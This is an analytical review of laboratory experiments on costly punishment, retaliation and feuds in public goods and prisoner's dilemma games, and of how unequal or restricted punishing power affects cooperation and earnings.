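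Punishment may also work less well for the shared resources that Ostrom and colleagues had in mind. In the standard public goods game, every token contributed brings the same return. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment with a more realistic shared resource, whose returns varied with how much people used it. Punishment did not raise cooperation or the yield of the resource, with or without communication. Communication worked much better and did not need to be combined with punishment. The strongest evidence that group members can discipline one another thus comes from a game in which what each person ought to do is unusually simple.

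### Punishers whom nobody could identify

Fehr and Gächter compared their players to British mining communities during the 1984 strike. People there boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate supporters of the "scab union", and expelled strikebreakers from football teams, bands and choirs. In a small town, strikebreakers could presumably see who was shunning them.

The students in Zurich could all punish one another, but punishers had little reason to fear targeted retaliation because identities were hidden and the experiment had no stage for responding to punishment.

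Some players seem to have wanted revenge anyway. A few people were punished even though they had contributed more than average, and Fehr and Gächter drew possible reasons from a questionnaire after the experiment. Some free riders may have punished cooperators because they expected cooperators to punish them. Others may have taken "blind revenge" after losing money in one round, punishing cooperators in the next because they guessed that a cooperator had been responsible. In Nikiforakis's version, players who wanted revenge knew who had punished them.

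## The case that the power to strike back undermines cooperation

In the Zurich experiments, free riders who lost money to a punisher could not retaliate. Nikiforakis added a stage in which they could. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008) reports that cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did with no punishment.

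Because punishers outside the laboratory are rarely safe from retaliation, Nikiforakis concluded in the 2004 draft that many groups need "a formal independent body" to enforce cooperation.

### The same game with a third stage

Eighty-four students took part at Royal Holloway, University of London, between December 2003 and March 2004. Sixty played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which they could punish each other and then retaliate. Of these, 36 played as strangers and 24 as partners in six fixed groups. The other 24 students were controls who played under Fehr and Gächter's rules, which had no third stage for retaliation.

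Striking back cost the same as punishing, except that points added up over the two stages. Two points normally cost 2 tokens, but a player who had already assigned someone 2 points paid 4 tokens to assign that person 2 more.

These averages come from the 2004 draft:

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Strangers, all rounds | Strangers, last round | Partners, all rounds | Partners, last round |
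|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sessions, no punishment | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Main sessions, punishment and reply | 3.8 | 3.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Control sessions, no punishment | 6.9 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Control sessions, punishment alone | 10.4 | 9.3 | 14.8 | 12.5 |

Among strangers, punishment made little difference to contributions when its targets could strike back. Among partners, all six groups contributed more when members could punish and strike back than when they could do neither, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But their contributions still fell from about 12 tokens to about 3.5. In the last round, 54 percent of these partners contributed nothing, whereas 82.5 percent of Fehr and Gächter's partners had contributed everything.

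Two of the averages do not match the draft's breakdown. The three stranger sessions with replies averaged 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8 tokens, so the overall average is 5.0, not 3.8. With this correction, strangers contributed 40 percent more when they could punish and reply, not the 5 percent more that Nikiforakis reported. Contributions rose in two of these sessions and fell in the third, where four of the twelve players never contributed. The six partner groups averaged 3.2 tokens in the last round, not 2.7.

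The control sessions are a weak benchmark because each had only 12 people, who happened to be more cooperative. Even with no punishment, they contributed nearly twice as much as players in the main sessions, so replies don't account for all of the gap between 14.8 and 8.4. Compared with what the same people contributed without punishment, partners' contributions rose by 136 percent with replies and 133 percent without them.

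The last round is better evidence for Nikiforakis's claim. In that round, punishment alone still added 9.5 tokens among partners and 6.4 among strangers. When punished players could strike back, punishment added only about 3 tokens among partners and 1.3 among strangers.

### Why punishment lost its force

Nikiforakis argued that cooperators held back from punishing because they feared retaliation. Players used only about 13 percent of their opportunities to punish, or 0.38 punishments per player per round. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the rate settled at 0.6 or slightly more, even though there was much less free riding to punish.

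The fear of retaliation was reasonable, since targets struck back 25 percent of the time among strangers and 30 percent of the time among partners. When partners struck back, they matched the original punishment 44 percent of the time and exceeded it 41 percent of the time.

Suppose again that three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. A contributor who spends 2 tokens on 2 points removes 8.8 tokens from the free rider. If the free rider retaliates with 2 points, the contributor loses a fifth of their 24 tokens, or 4.8. If the chance of that retaliation is 30 percent, punishing costs about 3.4 tokens on average instead of 2, so each token removed from the free rider costs the contributor 0.39 tokens instead of 0.23.

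In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a lone enforcer in a group of four never punishes once punishing costs a third of what it takes from the target. The model leaves out retaliation, so it applies only roughly here, but a moderate risk of retaliation could plausibly stop people who would otherwise punish. The punisher also bears all of the retaliation, while everyone benefits if the free rider starts contributing. Nikiforakis therefore expected people in larger groups to punish even less.

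In one partner group, three players contributed all 20 tokens in most rounds, while the fourth never contributed more than 13. The three punished little, and from round seven they cut their own contributions sharply. By the last round, the group's average contribution was 0.25 tokens. In another group, one player spent most of their money on punishment and assigned 77 points, but the others still did not contribute more. Only one group kept its contributions fairly high to the end, and its four members had all started by contributing similar amounts.

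Infrequent punishment is only indirect evidence that cooperators fear retaliation, because they may also stop punishing when they see it fail. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) found some support for the role of fear in a field experiment on real encounters between strangers, *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field*. People worried more about retaliation when the violation was more serious, and they were no more inclined to confront the violator. However, they were also no more inclined to withhold help, which presumably carries less risk, so fear may not be the whole explanation.

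Nikiforakis also found that only 30 percent of partners and 29 percent of strangers raised their contributions after being punished, compared with 89 and 78 percent in Zurich. The increases were about as large as those in Zurich.

Lighter punishment may explain part of this among strangers, whose average punishment was 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 in Zurich. It cannot explain the result among partners, who punished more heavily than partners in Zurich (2.2 points compared with 1.7). Even players who never struck back were reluctant to contribute more. Nikiforakis suggested that they saw how little cooperators were willing to punish and expected cooperation to collapse anyway. If so, cooperators' fear of retaliation made punishment both rarer and less convincing.

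### What the fights cost

Partners contributed 4.8 tokens more per round when players could punish and strike back than when they could do neither. The extra contributions were worth about 2.9 tokens to each player, but partners still earned less than they did without punishment in six of the ten rounds, and strangers earned less in nine.

A rough calculation from the draft's averages suggests that punishment among partners destroyed about 3 tokens per player per round, enough to cancel the gain from higher contributions, and that retaliation destroyed roughly one more. An average punishment of 2.2 points cost the punisher about 2.4 tokens and took 22 percent of the target's income, or about 5.5 tokens. There were 0.38 punishments per player per round.

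On these figures, most of the direct loss came from the original punishments. Replies did more harm by keeping those punishments from producing lasting cooperation than through the direct losses they caused. In the last two rounds, the difference in earnings almost disappeared because most players had stopped contributing and punishing.

### Anger, guilt and retaliation

Retaliation is harder to explain than punishment, because the person who retaliates has usually behaved badly first. In the 2008 article, Nikiforakis attributed retaliation partly to strategy and partly to a desire to return the punishment. A free rider may strike back to discourage further punishment, or simply out of anger.

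In *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, Hopfensitz and Reuben (2009) asked players how they felt before letting them decide whether to retaliate. The 162 students played in pairs. The first mover started with 150 points and the second mover with 100. The first mover could keep everything or give up 50 points, which the experimenters multiplied by six and passed to the second mover. The second mover could then return 150 points, 50 points or nothing.

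| Choices | First mover earns | Second mover earns |
|---|---|---|
| First mover keeps everything | 150 | 100 |
| Second mover returns 150 | 250 | 250 |
| Second mover returns 50 | 150 | 350 |
| Second mover returns nothing | 100 | 400 |

For 136 of the students, a punishment stage followed. The first mover could spend 1 point to remove 4 from the second mover, who could then retaliate at the same rate. They took turns until one of them stopped or had no points left to lose. Everyone played twice, with a different partner each time.

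Cooperation survived when players could punish and retaliate. Under those rules, 87 percent of first movers cooperated both times. With no punishment, 85 percent cooperated the first time and 46 percent the second. Second movers who received the transfer returned about 100 points on average with punishment and retaliation, compared with about 40 when nobody could punish.

This happened even though retaliation was common. First movers punished about two-thirds of the second movers who returned less than 150, and 40 percent of second movers who could strike back did so. First movers who had suffered retaliation were about as likely as others to cooperate and punish again in the second game.

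Price is one possible reason. Retaliation raised the average cost of removing a point from 0.25 to 0.40, which Hopfensitz and Reuben still considered inexpensive. Retaliating cost much more, about 1 point for each point removed, because more than half of the first movers who could punish again did so. Unlike a cooperator in a group of four, a first mover also had nobody else who could do the punishing.

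The result is weaker evidence against Nikiforakis than it looks. Each person played only twice, while cooperation in the public goods game took several rounds to decay. Only 26 students played without punishment, and nobody played a version in which punishers were safe from retaliation. Punishment also did not raise average earnings overall. With punishment, earnings were lower in the first game (189 points compared with 231) and slightly higher in the second (187 compared with 183), but neither difference was statistically significant.

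The players' reports of their feelings help explain who retaliates. Angry first movers punished 61 percent of the time, and the others 6 percent. Among second movers, anger did not predict retaliation by itself. All of those who felt angry but not guilty retaliated, and none of those who felt both angry and guilty did. The results for second movers describe very few people, since only about 20 had the chance to retaliate.

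A dislike of unequal earnings cannot explain all of this retaliation. Thirteen of the second movers who could retaliate still had at least as much money as the person who had punished them. Seven of these thirteen struck back, although this put them further ahead.

Guilt came from returning too little, and punishment did not seem to increase it. Second movers who felt guilty after being punished returned 50 points more in the next game, while those who felt no guilt returned 9 points less, although this difference could be due to chance. On this evidence, punishment works best on people who already believe they did something wrong.

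Targets' beliefs about the punisher may matter too. In *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, Munoz and Nikiforakis (2023) compared identical punishments from the victim of a selfish act and from an unaffected third party. Targets were 66 percent more likely to strike back at the victim than at the third party, and people more readily suspected the victim of wanting revenge.

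### When retaliation has no last round

Nikiforakis's third stage allowed one reply and then ended the round, but in real quarrels the person who is punished in return may want to respond again. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) opened a new punishment stage whenever someone had punished in the previous one, as long as players could still afford to continue.

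These rules also allowed higher-order punishment, which is punishment for how someone punished or failed to punish. Each punishment token removed 2 from the target, and the game had ten rounds. In the version most open to feuds, players kept the same identifying number throughout, so someone who could not take revenge in one round could do so in the next.

When a feud could carry over from round to round, players mostly avoided feuds by punishing free riders much less. Cooperation and earnings fell further and further behind those of groups in which nobody could avenge a punishment. This is stronger evidence for the fear explanation than the low punishment rate in the 2004 draft, because cooperation and earnings suffered even though there was little actual feuding.

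The size of the loss is less certain. An earlier version of the paper, *Feuds in the Laboratory?* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2008), reported no significant difference in total earnings. The decline in cooperation may also depend on the price of punishment and the length of the game. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reported a similar experiment with 30 rounds and a 1:3 punishment ratio, in which contributions were about as high with open-ended revenge as with safe punishment.

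### When people disagree about what is fair

Equal contributions are an obvious standard when everyone receives the same return from the project, but less so when some members benefit more than others.

Suppose that each token in the project pays 0.5 tokens to each of two members and 0.3 to each of the other two. If everyone contributes all 20 tokens, the first two earn 40 each and the others earn 24 each. People could reasonably think that everyone should contribute the same amount, or that everyone should end up with the same earnings. Earnings would be equal if the first two contributed 20 tokens each and the others about 9 each. A member with the lower return who contributes 9 tokens is therefore following the equal-earnings rule, but is free riding according to anyone who expects equal contributions.

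In *Normative Conflict & Feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2011) created disagreement of this kind by giving group members different returns. In these groups, punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud than in groups where everyone benefited equally. This fits what Hopfensitz and Reuben found about guilt, although their players were in pairs. People who think they followed a fair rule have no reason to feel guilty, and they may see the punisher as the rule-breaker.

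Cooperation did not collapse in the experiment. The possibility of a feud helped sustain it, but feuding wiped out everything gained from the extra cooperation. The experiment therefore supports the claim that retaliation can waste the benefits of cooperation, but not the claim that it reduces cooperation.

### Reading the reasons for retaliation

Most of these experiments infer motives from what players did. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had some players decide in teams and studied what the teammates wrote to one another. The researchers asked whether teams punish and retaliate as individuals do, and why the chance to retaliate keeps groups from doing better.

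The participants were 336 students at the University of York, recruited between August 2023 and November 2024. They played the public goods game for 15 rounds in groups of four players, who were either all individuals or all teams of three. Team members chatted for one minute before each decision. Each member then submitted a choice, and the middle one became the team's choice.

| | No punishment | Punishment and reply |
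|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 12 groups, 48 people | 12 groups, 48 people |
| Teams of three | 10 groups, 120 people | 10 groups, 120 people |

Each point spent on punishment or a reply removed 3 points from the target. Replies followed the same rules as in Nikiforakis's experiment, and identifying letters changed every round.

Punishment with replies raised contributions and earnings modestly, for both individuals and teams, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With 10 or 12 groups in each treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a real but moderate improvement. Individuals' contributions declined significantly when nobody could punish, and the chance to punish and reply helped prevent this decline. That is a better outcome than in Nikiforakis's groups, where contributions fell steadily.

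The experiment cannot show how much harm the replies did, because no group could punish without facing a reply. Kamei and Tabero took that harm as established by earlier work, including Nikiforakis's article and a study by Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair. Their own comparison shows only that punishment and replies together brought little improvement over having neither.

They found that replies did not favor people who punished for good reasons. Most of the original punishment fell on players who had contributed less than the group average, and antisocial punishment, aimed at people who cooperated, was much lighter. Players who had punished low contributors lost an average of 1.9 points to replies and antisocial punishers lost 2.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Replies could have helped if they had fallen mainly on antisocial punishers.

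Two coders read the teams' conversations and classified the reasons members gave. Teams punished more when members pointed to a low contribution or expressed anger or enjoyment of punishment, and less when they were content with how the game was going. Only emotional reasons reliably predicted whether a team struck back. This suggests that the strategic motive Nikiforakis had proposed alongside the desire to hit back played little part.

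Fear of retaliation was not among the reasons that significantly affected how much teams punished. This is only weak evidence against the fear explanation, because a team that has already decided not to risk punishing anyone has little reason to discuss retaliation.

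## The case for giving one member, or some members, more power to punish

When everyone in a group can punish, several people may pay to punish the same free rider, or each may wait for somebody else to do it. Punishers also risk revenge. O'Gorman and colleagues argued that a group could avoid these problems by letting only one member punish. That member would not duplicate anyone's effort or be able to leave the job to others, and the rest of the group would have no power to retaliate. The researchers suggested that leaders in small societies often fill this role.

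A milder version of the idea lets everyone punish but gives some members more power. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace trace it to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who argued that a few very powerful actors can often establish a pattern of behavior even if nobody else is willing to punish.

### One punisher in each group

O'Gorman and colleagues recruited 136 students at the University of Kent and regrouped them into fours every round. Each player had 20 tokens, and each token put into the common project paid 0.5 tokens to every member of the group. Everyone first played six rounds without punishment. For the next six rounds, some players continued as before, and some joined groups in which everyone could punish. The rest joined groups in which only one member could punish each round, and the computer picked that member at random after everyone had contributed. Punishers paid one token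 for every three tokens deducted from the person they punished.

These estimates adjust for how much players had contributed in the first six rounds:

| Difference from groups without punishment, in tokens per player per round | Everyone could punish | One member could punish |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Earnings | −14.4 | −7.6 |

A single punisher raised contributions almost as much as four did. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either arrangement. Punishment made little difference in the first round, but after that contributions fell by about a token per round in groups without it and held steady in groups with it. By the last round, contributions were about 6 tokens higher where everyone could punish, and about 5 higher where one member could, than in groups without punishment.

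The earnings support only part of the argument. Groups with one punisher earned more than groups with four but less than groups with none. When every member contributes one more token, each member earns one more token. Punishment therefore destroyed about 17 tokens per player per round when everyone could punish and about 10 when one member could.

O'Gorman and colleagues expected punishment to raise earnings in a longer game, because contributions without it would keep falling. But their estimates imply that players earned only about 20 tokens per round with a single punisher and about 14 with four, and players who never contribute or punish also earn 20. Punishment would therefore raise earnings in a longer game only if groups came to need less of it, and earnings under punishment showed no clear rise over the six rounds.

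Lone punishers used their power more readily than O'Gorman and colleagues had expected. They took 57 percent of their opportunities to punish, compared with 39 percent when everyone could punish, and they spent more. Knowing that nobody else could punish may have removed the temptation to wait. Being singled out may also have made them feel that the experimenters wanted them to punish.

### When one punisher is enough

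When group members have unequal power, they can also settle who should act without discussing it. An experiment with 216 students in Zurich tested this with a simpler problem. In each round, one of four group members could steal half the endowment of each of the other three. Any victim could then pay to recover everyone's money. One payment was enough, and any more were wasted.

Suppose that each victim loses 50 tokens and that recovering the money costs 25. A victim who pays ends up 25 tokens better off than if nobody had acted. A victim who waits gains 50 if somebody else pays, and nothing otherwise. If each victim pays with probability *p*, paying and waiting are equally attractive when

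50 − 25 = 50 × [1 − (1 − *p*)²],

which gives *p* ≈ 0.29. All three victims then wait about 35 percent of the time, and the thief keeps the money even though any one of them would have gained by acting.

In some groups, one member could recover the money slightly more cheaply than the others. In the second half of the experiment, thieves also paid a fine whenever a victim acted.

| | Equal costs | One member's cost slightly lower |
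|---|---|---|
| **Acting cost less than the victim had lost** | | |
| Thefts that at least one victim punished | 73% | 81% |
| Thefts that exactly one victim punished | 50% | 66% |
| Theft rate once thieves faced a fine | 39% | 21% |
| **Acting cost more than the victim had lost** | | |
| Thefts that at least one victim punished | 44% | 60% |
| Thefts that exactly one victim punished | 35% | 53% |
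| Theft rate once thieves faced a fine | 63% | 41% |

A small difference in what members paid to punish made punishment more reliable and less wasteful, and theft less common. The member with the lowest cost did most of the punishing, even when it meant losing money. This is good evidence that inequality helps people coordinate, but the game suited a lone punisher unusually well because one member's payment was always enough to punish the thief, and everyone knew who the thief was. In a public goods game, deterring a free rider may take a larger penalty than one member is willing to pay for.

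### Unequal power when everyone can punish

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace tested unequal power in the public goods game itself. In their unequal groups, one strong member could remove more tokens for each token spent than each of the three weak members could. They compared four degrees of inequality with two kinds of equal group, and accounted for each group's average power.

It was hard to predict whether equal or unequal groups would do better. Suppose that each member of an equal group of four removes 3 tokens per token spent, while in an unequal group the strong member removes 6 and the others remove 2 each, so the average is 3 in both. If everyone else spends one token on punishing a weak free rider, that person loses 10 tokens in the unequal group and 9 in the equal one. A strong free rider loses only 6. The strong member can discipline others with fewer tokens but has less to fear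 from them, and the group depends heavily on what that member wants. If the strong member free rides, people who cooperate only when others do may stop contributing.

In the experiment, these effects seem to have roughly canceled out. Nikiforakis and his co-authors found that unequal groups were as cooperative and efficient as equal ones. Strong members punished more and earned more than weak members.

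The result supports the claim that a group can do as well with concentrated power as with equal power, but not that it will do better. If total earnings are about the same and the strong member takes a larger share, the weak members are worse off than they would be in an equal group.

It is less clear why the strong members earned more than the others. A 2007 draft by Nikiforakis and his co-authors reported that strong members contributed less, whereas the published article reports similar contributions. If strong members contributed as much as the others and punished more, they presumably earned more because they lost less to punishment.

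Targets did not learn who had punished them, so they could not direct revenge at the strong member. The experiment therefore shows how groups share out punishment when power is unequal, but not whether greater power protects a punisher from retaliation.

### Who can punish the punisher?

Other experiments varied which members could punish which others. *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments* (Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter, 2010) compared eight of these punishment networks, with 264 participants in New York and Berkeley. The computer formed new groups of four in each of 15 rounds, but participants kept the same network position throughout. They could see individual contributions only from the people they could punish. Removing one token from another member cost the punisher half a token.

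In the "prison guard" network, one member could see and punish the other three, and nobody could punish the guard. Members contributed less in this network, and in others with a broken chain of monitoring, than in networks where a chain of monitoring linked every member to every other.

Cooperation did not seem to require many punishers. In one network, the members formed a circle and each could punish only the next person. They contributed 60 percent of their tokens on average, compared with 56 percent when everyone could punish everyone, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment by Carpenter had found lower contributions in a similar circle, so one punisher per person may not be enough.

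The prison guard result conflicts with O'Gorman and colleagues' finding, perhaps partly because the guard's role was permanent. In O'Gorman and colleagues' experiment, players decided how much to contribute before learning who would be able to punish, so nobody could count on being safe from punishment, whereas the guard always could. In *Promoting cooperation*, Nosenzo and Sefton gave one member sole power to punish for all ten rounds, and punishment worked less well than when everyone had that power, which is consistent with this explanation. But Carpenter and colleagues also used a weaker punishment (1:2 instead of 1:3) and let fewer people see who had contributed what. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of permanence.

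In a further experiment, in Britain and the United States, three members of each group could punish one another, while the fourth was exempt and could neither punish nor be punished. The exempt member contributed an average of 3.9 out of 10 tokens, compared with 5.9 for the others. The exempt member also earned more, 20.8 tokens per round compared with 16.0, partly because they spent nothing on punishment.

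In groups with one privileged free rider, the other three members contributed almost as much as members of groups in which everyone could punish, who averaged 6.5 tokens. Splitting the group into two pairs, whose members could punish only each other, reduced contributions more, nearly to the level without punishment. This happened even when each person could punish the other more heavily.

Players in this experiment kept the same identifying letters and could see who had punished them. They tended to punish those people in the next round, whether or not the earlier punisher had contributed more than average. Limiting who can punish whom therefore does not end revenge if connected players can still punish each other.

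### How the punisher gets the job

If the power-holder's own behavior matters, a group might do better by giving the power to someone who contributes. *Enforcing Cooperation in Public Goods Games* tested this idea with 276 students at the University of Trento. They played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens per round and the same rising prices for punishment that Fehr and Gächter used.

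| Who could punish | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.3 |
| One member, chosen at random each round | 9.0 |
| The top contributor, chosen each round | 13.3 |
| The top contributor, chosen every four rounds | 8.8 |
| One random member, who could not punish the top contributor | 7.8 |

A randomly chosen punisher did as well as universal punishment, as in O'Gorman and colleagues' experiment. But here, groups that could not punish at all contributed about as much as groups with universal punishment. Only the top-contributor rule with a new choice every round clearly raised contributions, and it also produced higher earnings than universal punishment. Its earnings did not differ significantly from those with a random punisher, because random punishers spent much less on punishment.

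Top contributors were not reliably public-spirited. When the role lasted four rounds, those who won it had contributed 18.3 tokens on average in the round that decided it. In the next three rounds, when they could punish others without being punished themselves, they contributed 6.0. About 45 percent of punishment under this rule was antisocial, meaning here that it fell on people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. The share was 30 percent when the punisher was chosen at random and about 20 percent when everyone could punish.

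The whole group followed a similar pattern. Contributions averaged 13.1 tokens in rounds that decided who would punish and 7.4 in the rounds between. The higher average was almost the same as when the top contributor was chosen to punish every round. Frequent competition for the role seems to have kept contributions up, regardless of how the winners used their power to punish.

The manuscript attributes this competition to a desire to punish. Protecting the top contributor from a random punisher did not raise contributions, which suggests that players were not competing for the safety that came with the role. But punishers under the successful rule had contributed 17.2 tokens on average, compared with 9.1 for random punishers, and a selfish player may have expected harsher treatment from someone who had contributed a lot. The experiment does not separate this fear from a desire to hold the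 power.

### An "undemocratic" penalty

In *Alleviation and Sanctions in Social Dilemma Games*, Drouvelis (2015) found that an "undemocratic" punishment rule lowered both contributions and earnings. Despite its name, the rule gave all members equal power. Every player automatically lost 10 tokens per round, whatever they had contributed. The others could then restore three of those tokens for every token they paid, and each could spend up to 2 tokens on each person.

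Seventy-six students at the University of Nottingham played ten rounds under this rule and ten with ordinary punishment, in fixed groups of four.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Automatic penalty | Ordinary punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic penalty first | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Ordinary punishment first | 10.2 | 13.3 |

The rule itself partly caused the lower earnings. Restoring all 10 tokens cost the others 4, so the penalty cost the group at least 4 tokens per player per round, whereas ordinary punishment costs nothing when nobody uses it.

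The automatic penalty also gave players less influence over free riders. A player who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 10 tokens in this game. Under ordinary punishment, the other three could together take away up to 18 tokens, more than enough to make free riding unprofitable. Under the automatic penalty, they could at most refuse to restore the 10 tokens, which would only cancel the gain. The experiment is therefore evidence against penalties that fall on cooperators and free riders alike, but it provides little evidence about giving one member more power.

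## Whether unequal or restricted power prevents retaliation in pairs

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace studied unequal groups in which hidden identities protected the strong member from revenge. A two-player game removes that protection, so it is a harder test of whether having more power than the target protects a punisher from retaliation.

There is some evidence from animals that unequal power prevents retaliation. Bone and colleagues describe cleaner fish, which sometimes work in pairs to pick parasites off larger "client" fish. The male cleaner is bigger than the female, and he punishes her if she cheats by biting the client. She never retaliates. People might also put up with punishment from someone who can hurt them more than they can hurt back.

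### When both players can punish

Dreber and colleagues ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players could punish, giving up 1 unit to take 4 from the other. The 104 participants came from Boston-area colleges and played about 24 games each, with a new anonymous partner for each game. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner either 2 or 3, depending on the session. Control groups played without punishment.

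| | Partner gains 2, no punishment | Partner gains 2, with punishment | Partner gains 3, no punishment | Partner gains 3, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to cooperate | 21.2% | 52.4% | 43.0% | 59.7% |
| Choices to punish | – | 7.6% | – | 5.8% |
| Implied earnings per player per round | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Cooperation rose sharply, but average earnings did not change significantly. The bottom row, calculated from how often players made each choice, shows why. An act of cooperation adds 1 unit to the pair's total when the partner gains 2, and 2 units when the partner gains 3. Defection only moves money from one player to the other. Each punishment destroys 5 units, which cancels the benefit of five acts of cooperation in the first case and two and a half in the second.

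The players who punished most earned least. In the less generous game, none of the top five earners ever punished. High earners usually responded to defection by defecting, while low earners responded by punishing. Dreber and colleagues concluded that punishment is "maladaptive" in games of cooperation, meaning it harms the people who use it.

Some of the harm came from retaliation. In one six-round game, a player punished a defector, the defector punished back, and they ended with −20 and −14 units. Punishment could also fail without retaliation. Another player punished the same partner four times in a row, but the partner kept defecting, and they finished with −10 and −9 units.

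Much of the punishers' disadvantage was the immediate cost of punishing. A player who defects gains 1 unit and a player who punishes pays 1, so punishing instead of defecting costs 2 units. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, each extra punishment went with total earnings about 3.3 units lower in the less generous game and 2.3 units lower in the other. Subtracting the 2 units leaves about 1.3 units in the first game and 0.3 in the second attributable to retaliation and lost cooperation.

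The ranking of players also can't show that punishment was useless. Partners changed after every game and did not know each other's histories. A player who never punished still met partners who had reason to fear punishment, because other players did punish. If punishers make everyone behave better and pay for it themselves, they will earn less than those who don't punish.

*When Punishment Pays* (2013) makes a good objection to the design, which forced players to choose between punishing and cooperating. The article also argues that pairs don't need punishment because they can easily reach full cooperation through tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. That claim fits the data less well, since players without punishment cooperated only 21 and 43 percent of the time.

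### The same kind of game in Beijing

In *Costly punishment does not always increase cooperation* (2009), Wu, Zhang and colleagues reported two similar experiments with university students in Beijing. Cooperation stayed the same in one and fell in the other. The researchers attributed the difference from the Boston results to cultural attitudes to cooperation and punishment.

According to Cognition and Culture's *Experimental demonstration of cultural attitudes to punishment?*, the clearest difference was in the first round, when more than a quarter of the Chinese participants punished their partner, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the Americans. First-round punishment cannot be a response to defection, because the partner has not yet acted. Wu and colleagues suggested that players were trying to establish authority, and cited a Chinese phrase for dealing someone a blow at the first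 encounter.

Punishing a partner early is a poor way to start a partnership, whatever its purpose. A cooperator who is punished in the first round pays 1 unit to cooperate and loses 4 more. Dreber and colleagues saw cooperation break down in a game between two Americans who had both cooperated in the first round. One of them then punished the other without provocation, and both defected in the next round.

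It is less clear that culture explains why more people in Beijing struck first. Cognition and Culture notes that earlier experiments and the World Values Survey had found high levels of trust and cooperation in China. Something in the instructions or the setting may have led the Chinese students to see the game as a contest. Nobody varied the instructions within either city, so both explanations remain open. Hokkaido University's *Is punishment as effective as we think?* describes a later experiment with 225 students in China, in which the option to punish also failed to raise cooperation. That experiment placed players in a fixed network for 50 rounds, so it supports the Beijing result but does not explain it.

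### Punishment that only cooperators can use

One solution to retaliation and unprovoked attacks is to let only people who have cooperated punish others. Xiao and Kunreuther (2012), in *Punishment and Cooperation in Stochastic Social Dilemmas*, tested this rule with 310 students at the University of Pennsylvania.

The game resembles the problem of two airlines that transfer bags to each other, where each is at risk if the other does not screen its luggage. Each player started a round with 48 talers, the experiment's currency, and could spend 12 on protection. If both paid, neither lost anything more. If only one paid, that player lost 22 talers in total and the partner lost 10. If neither paid, each lost 15. Each player therefore always lost less by skipping protection, but both did better if both paid than if neither did.

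In another version, a disaster that cost each player 24 talers happened 40 percent of the time if one player skipped protection and 64 percent of the time if both did. Average losses were almost the same as in the version with certain losses.

Some pairs could not punish. In others, both players could pay 1 taler to remove 3 from the partner, up to 24. In the remaining pairs, only a player who had paid for protection could punish, and only if the partner had not. Sanctioning was therefore one-sided in any round, but either player could gain the power by cooperating. Pairs stayed together for ten rounds.

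| | No punishment | Both could punish | Only cooperators could punish defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, certain losses | 34% | 52% | 85% |
| Cooperation, uncertain losses | 37% | 48% | 65% |
| Earnings per round, certain losses | 33.5 | 30.8 | 33.6 |
| Earnings per round, uncertain losses | 33.3 | 30.9 | 33.1 |

The restricted rule clearly raised cooperation in both versions. Open punishment did not raise it significantly in either, but each condition had only 23 to 32 pairs, so an increase from 34 to 52 percent could well be real. The participants were American students, so a weak response to open punishment is not unique to Beijing.

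When both players could punish, much of the punishment was revenge. With uncertain losses, players punished 70 percent of the defectors who had punished them in the previous round and only 8 percent of the defectors who had not. Cooperating gave little protection, as players also punished 76 percent of the cooperators who had just punished them. With certain losses, that figure was 42 percent. Larger punishments made cooperators less likely to cooperate in the next round and did not make defectors more likely to do so.

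Revenge also cost players unusually little. The experimenters paid only one randomly chosen pair, for one randomly chosen round, on top of a fixed fee of $10, so most of the talers that players spent on punishment never cost them real money.

Under the restricted rule, a player could take revenge only by cooperating when the other player defected. This almost never happened. Across the two versions, Xiao and Kunreuther recorded only 13 cases in which a player who had just punished could be punished in the next round.

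Besides preventing revenge, the rule protected cooperators from unprovoked punishment. It also gave players who feared punishment a way to avoid it, since nobody could punish a player who had paid for protection. Xiao and Kunreuther did not test these effects separately, so the size of the improvement does not measure how much damage retaliation does.

Uncertainty weakened the rule because it made cooperators less willing to punish. They punished 86 percent of defecting partners when losses were certain and 56 percent when losses depended on chance. Whether the disaster had actually happened did not significantly affect punishment. Xiao and Kunreuther suggest that skipping protection can look like a reasonable gamble, so the partner is less sure that it deserves punishment. When both players could punish, uncertainty had no clear effect on cooperation, perhaps because less punishment also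 meant less revenge.

Even the restricted rule, which increased cooperation, did not raise players' earnings. Full cooperation would have left each player with 36 talers per round, only 3 more than if nobody had cooperated. When losses were certain, players under the restricted rule spent an average of 0.44 talers per round on punishment, which destroyed about 1.8 talers in all. This canceled almost all of the gain from increased cooperation. Punishment might have paid for itself in a game where cooperation was worth more.

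### Strong and weak partners

Xiao and Kunreuther's players could earn the power to punish, whereas Bone and colleagues randomly assigned players to be permanently weak or strong. For each unit spent on punishment, a weak player took one unit from the partner and a strong player took four. Each of the 120 participants played 50 rounds with a partner of each type. Players could sit out a round, so nobody was forced to play with a bullying partner.

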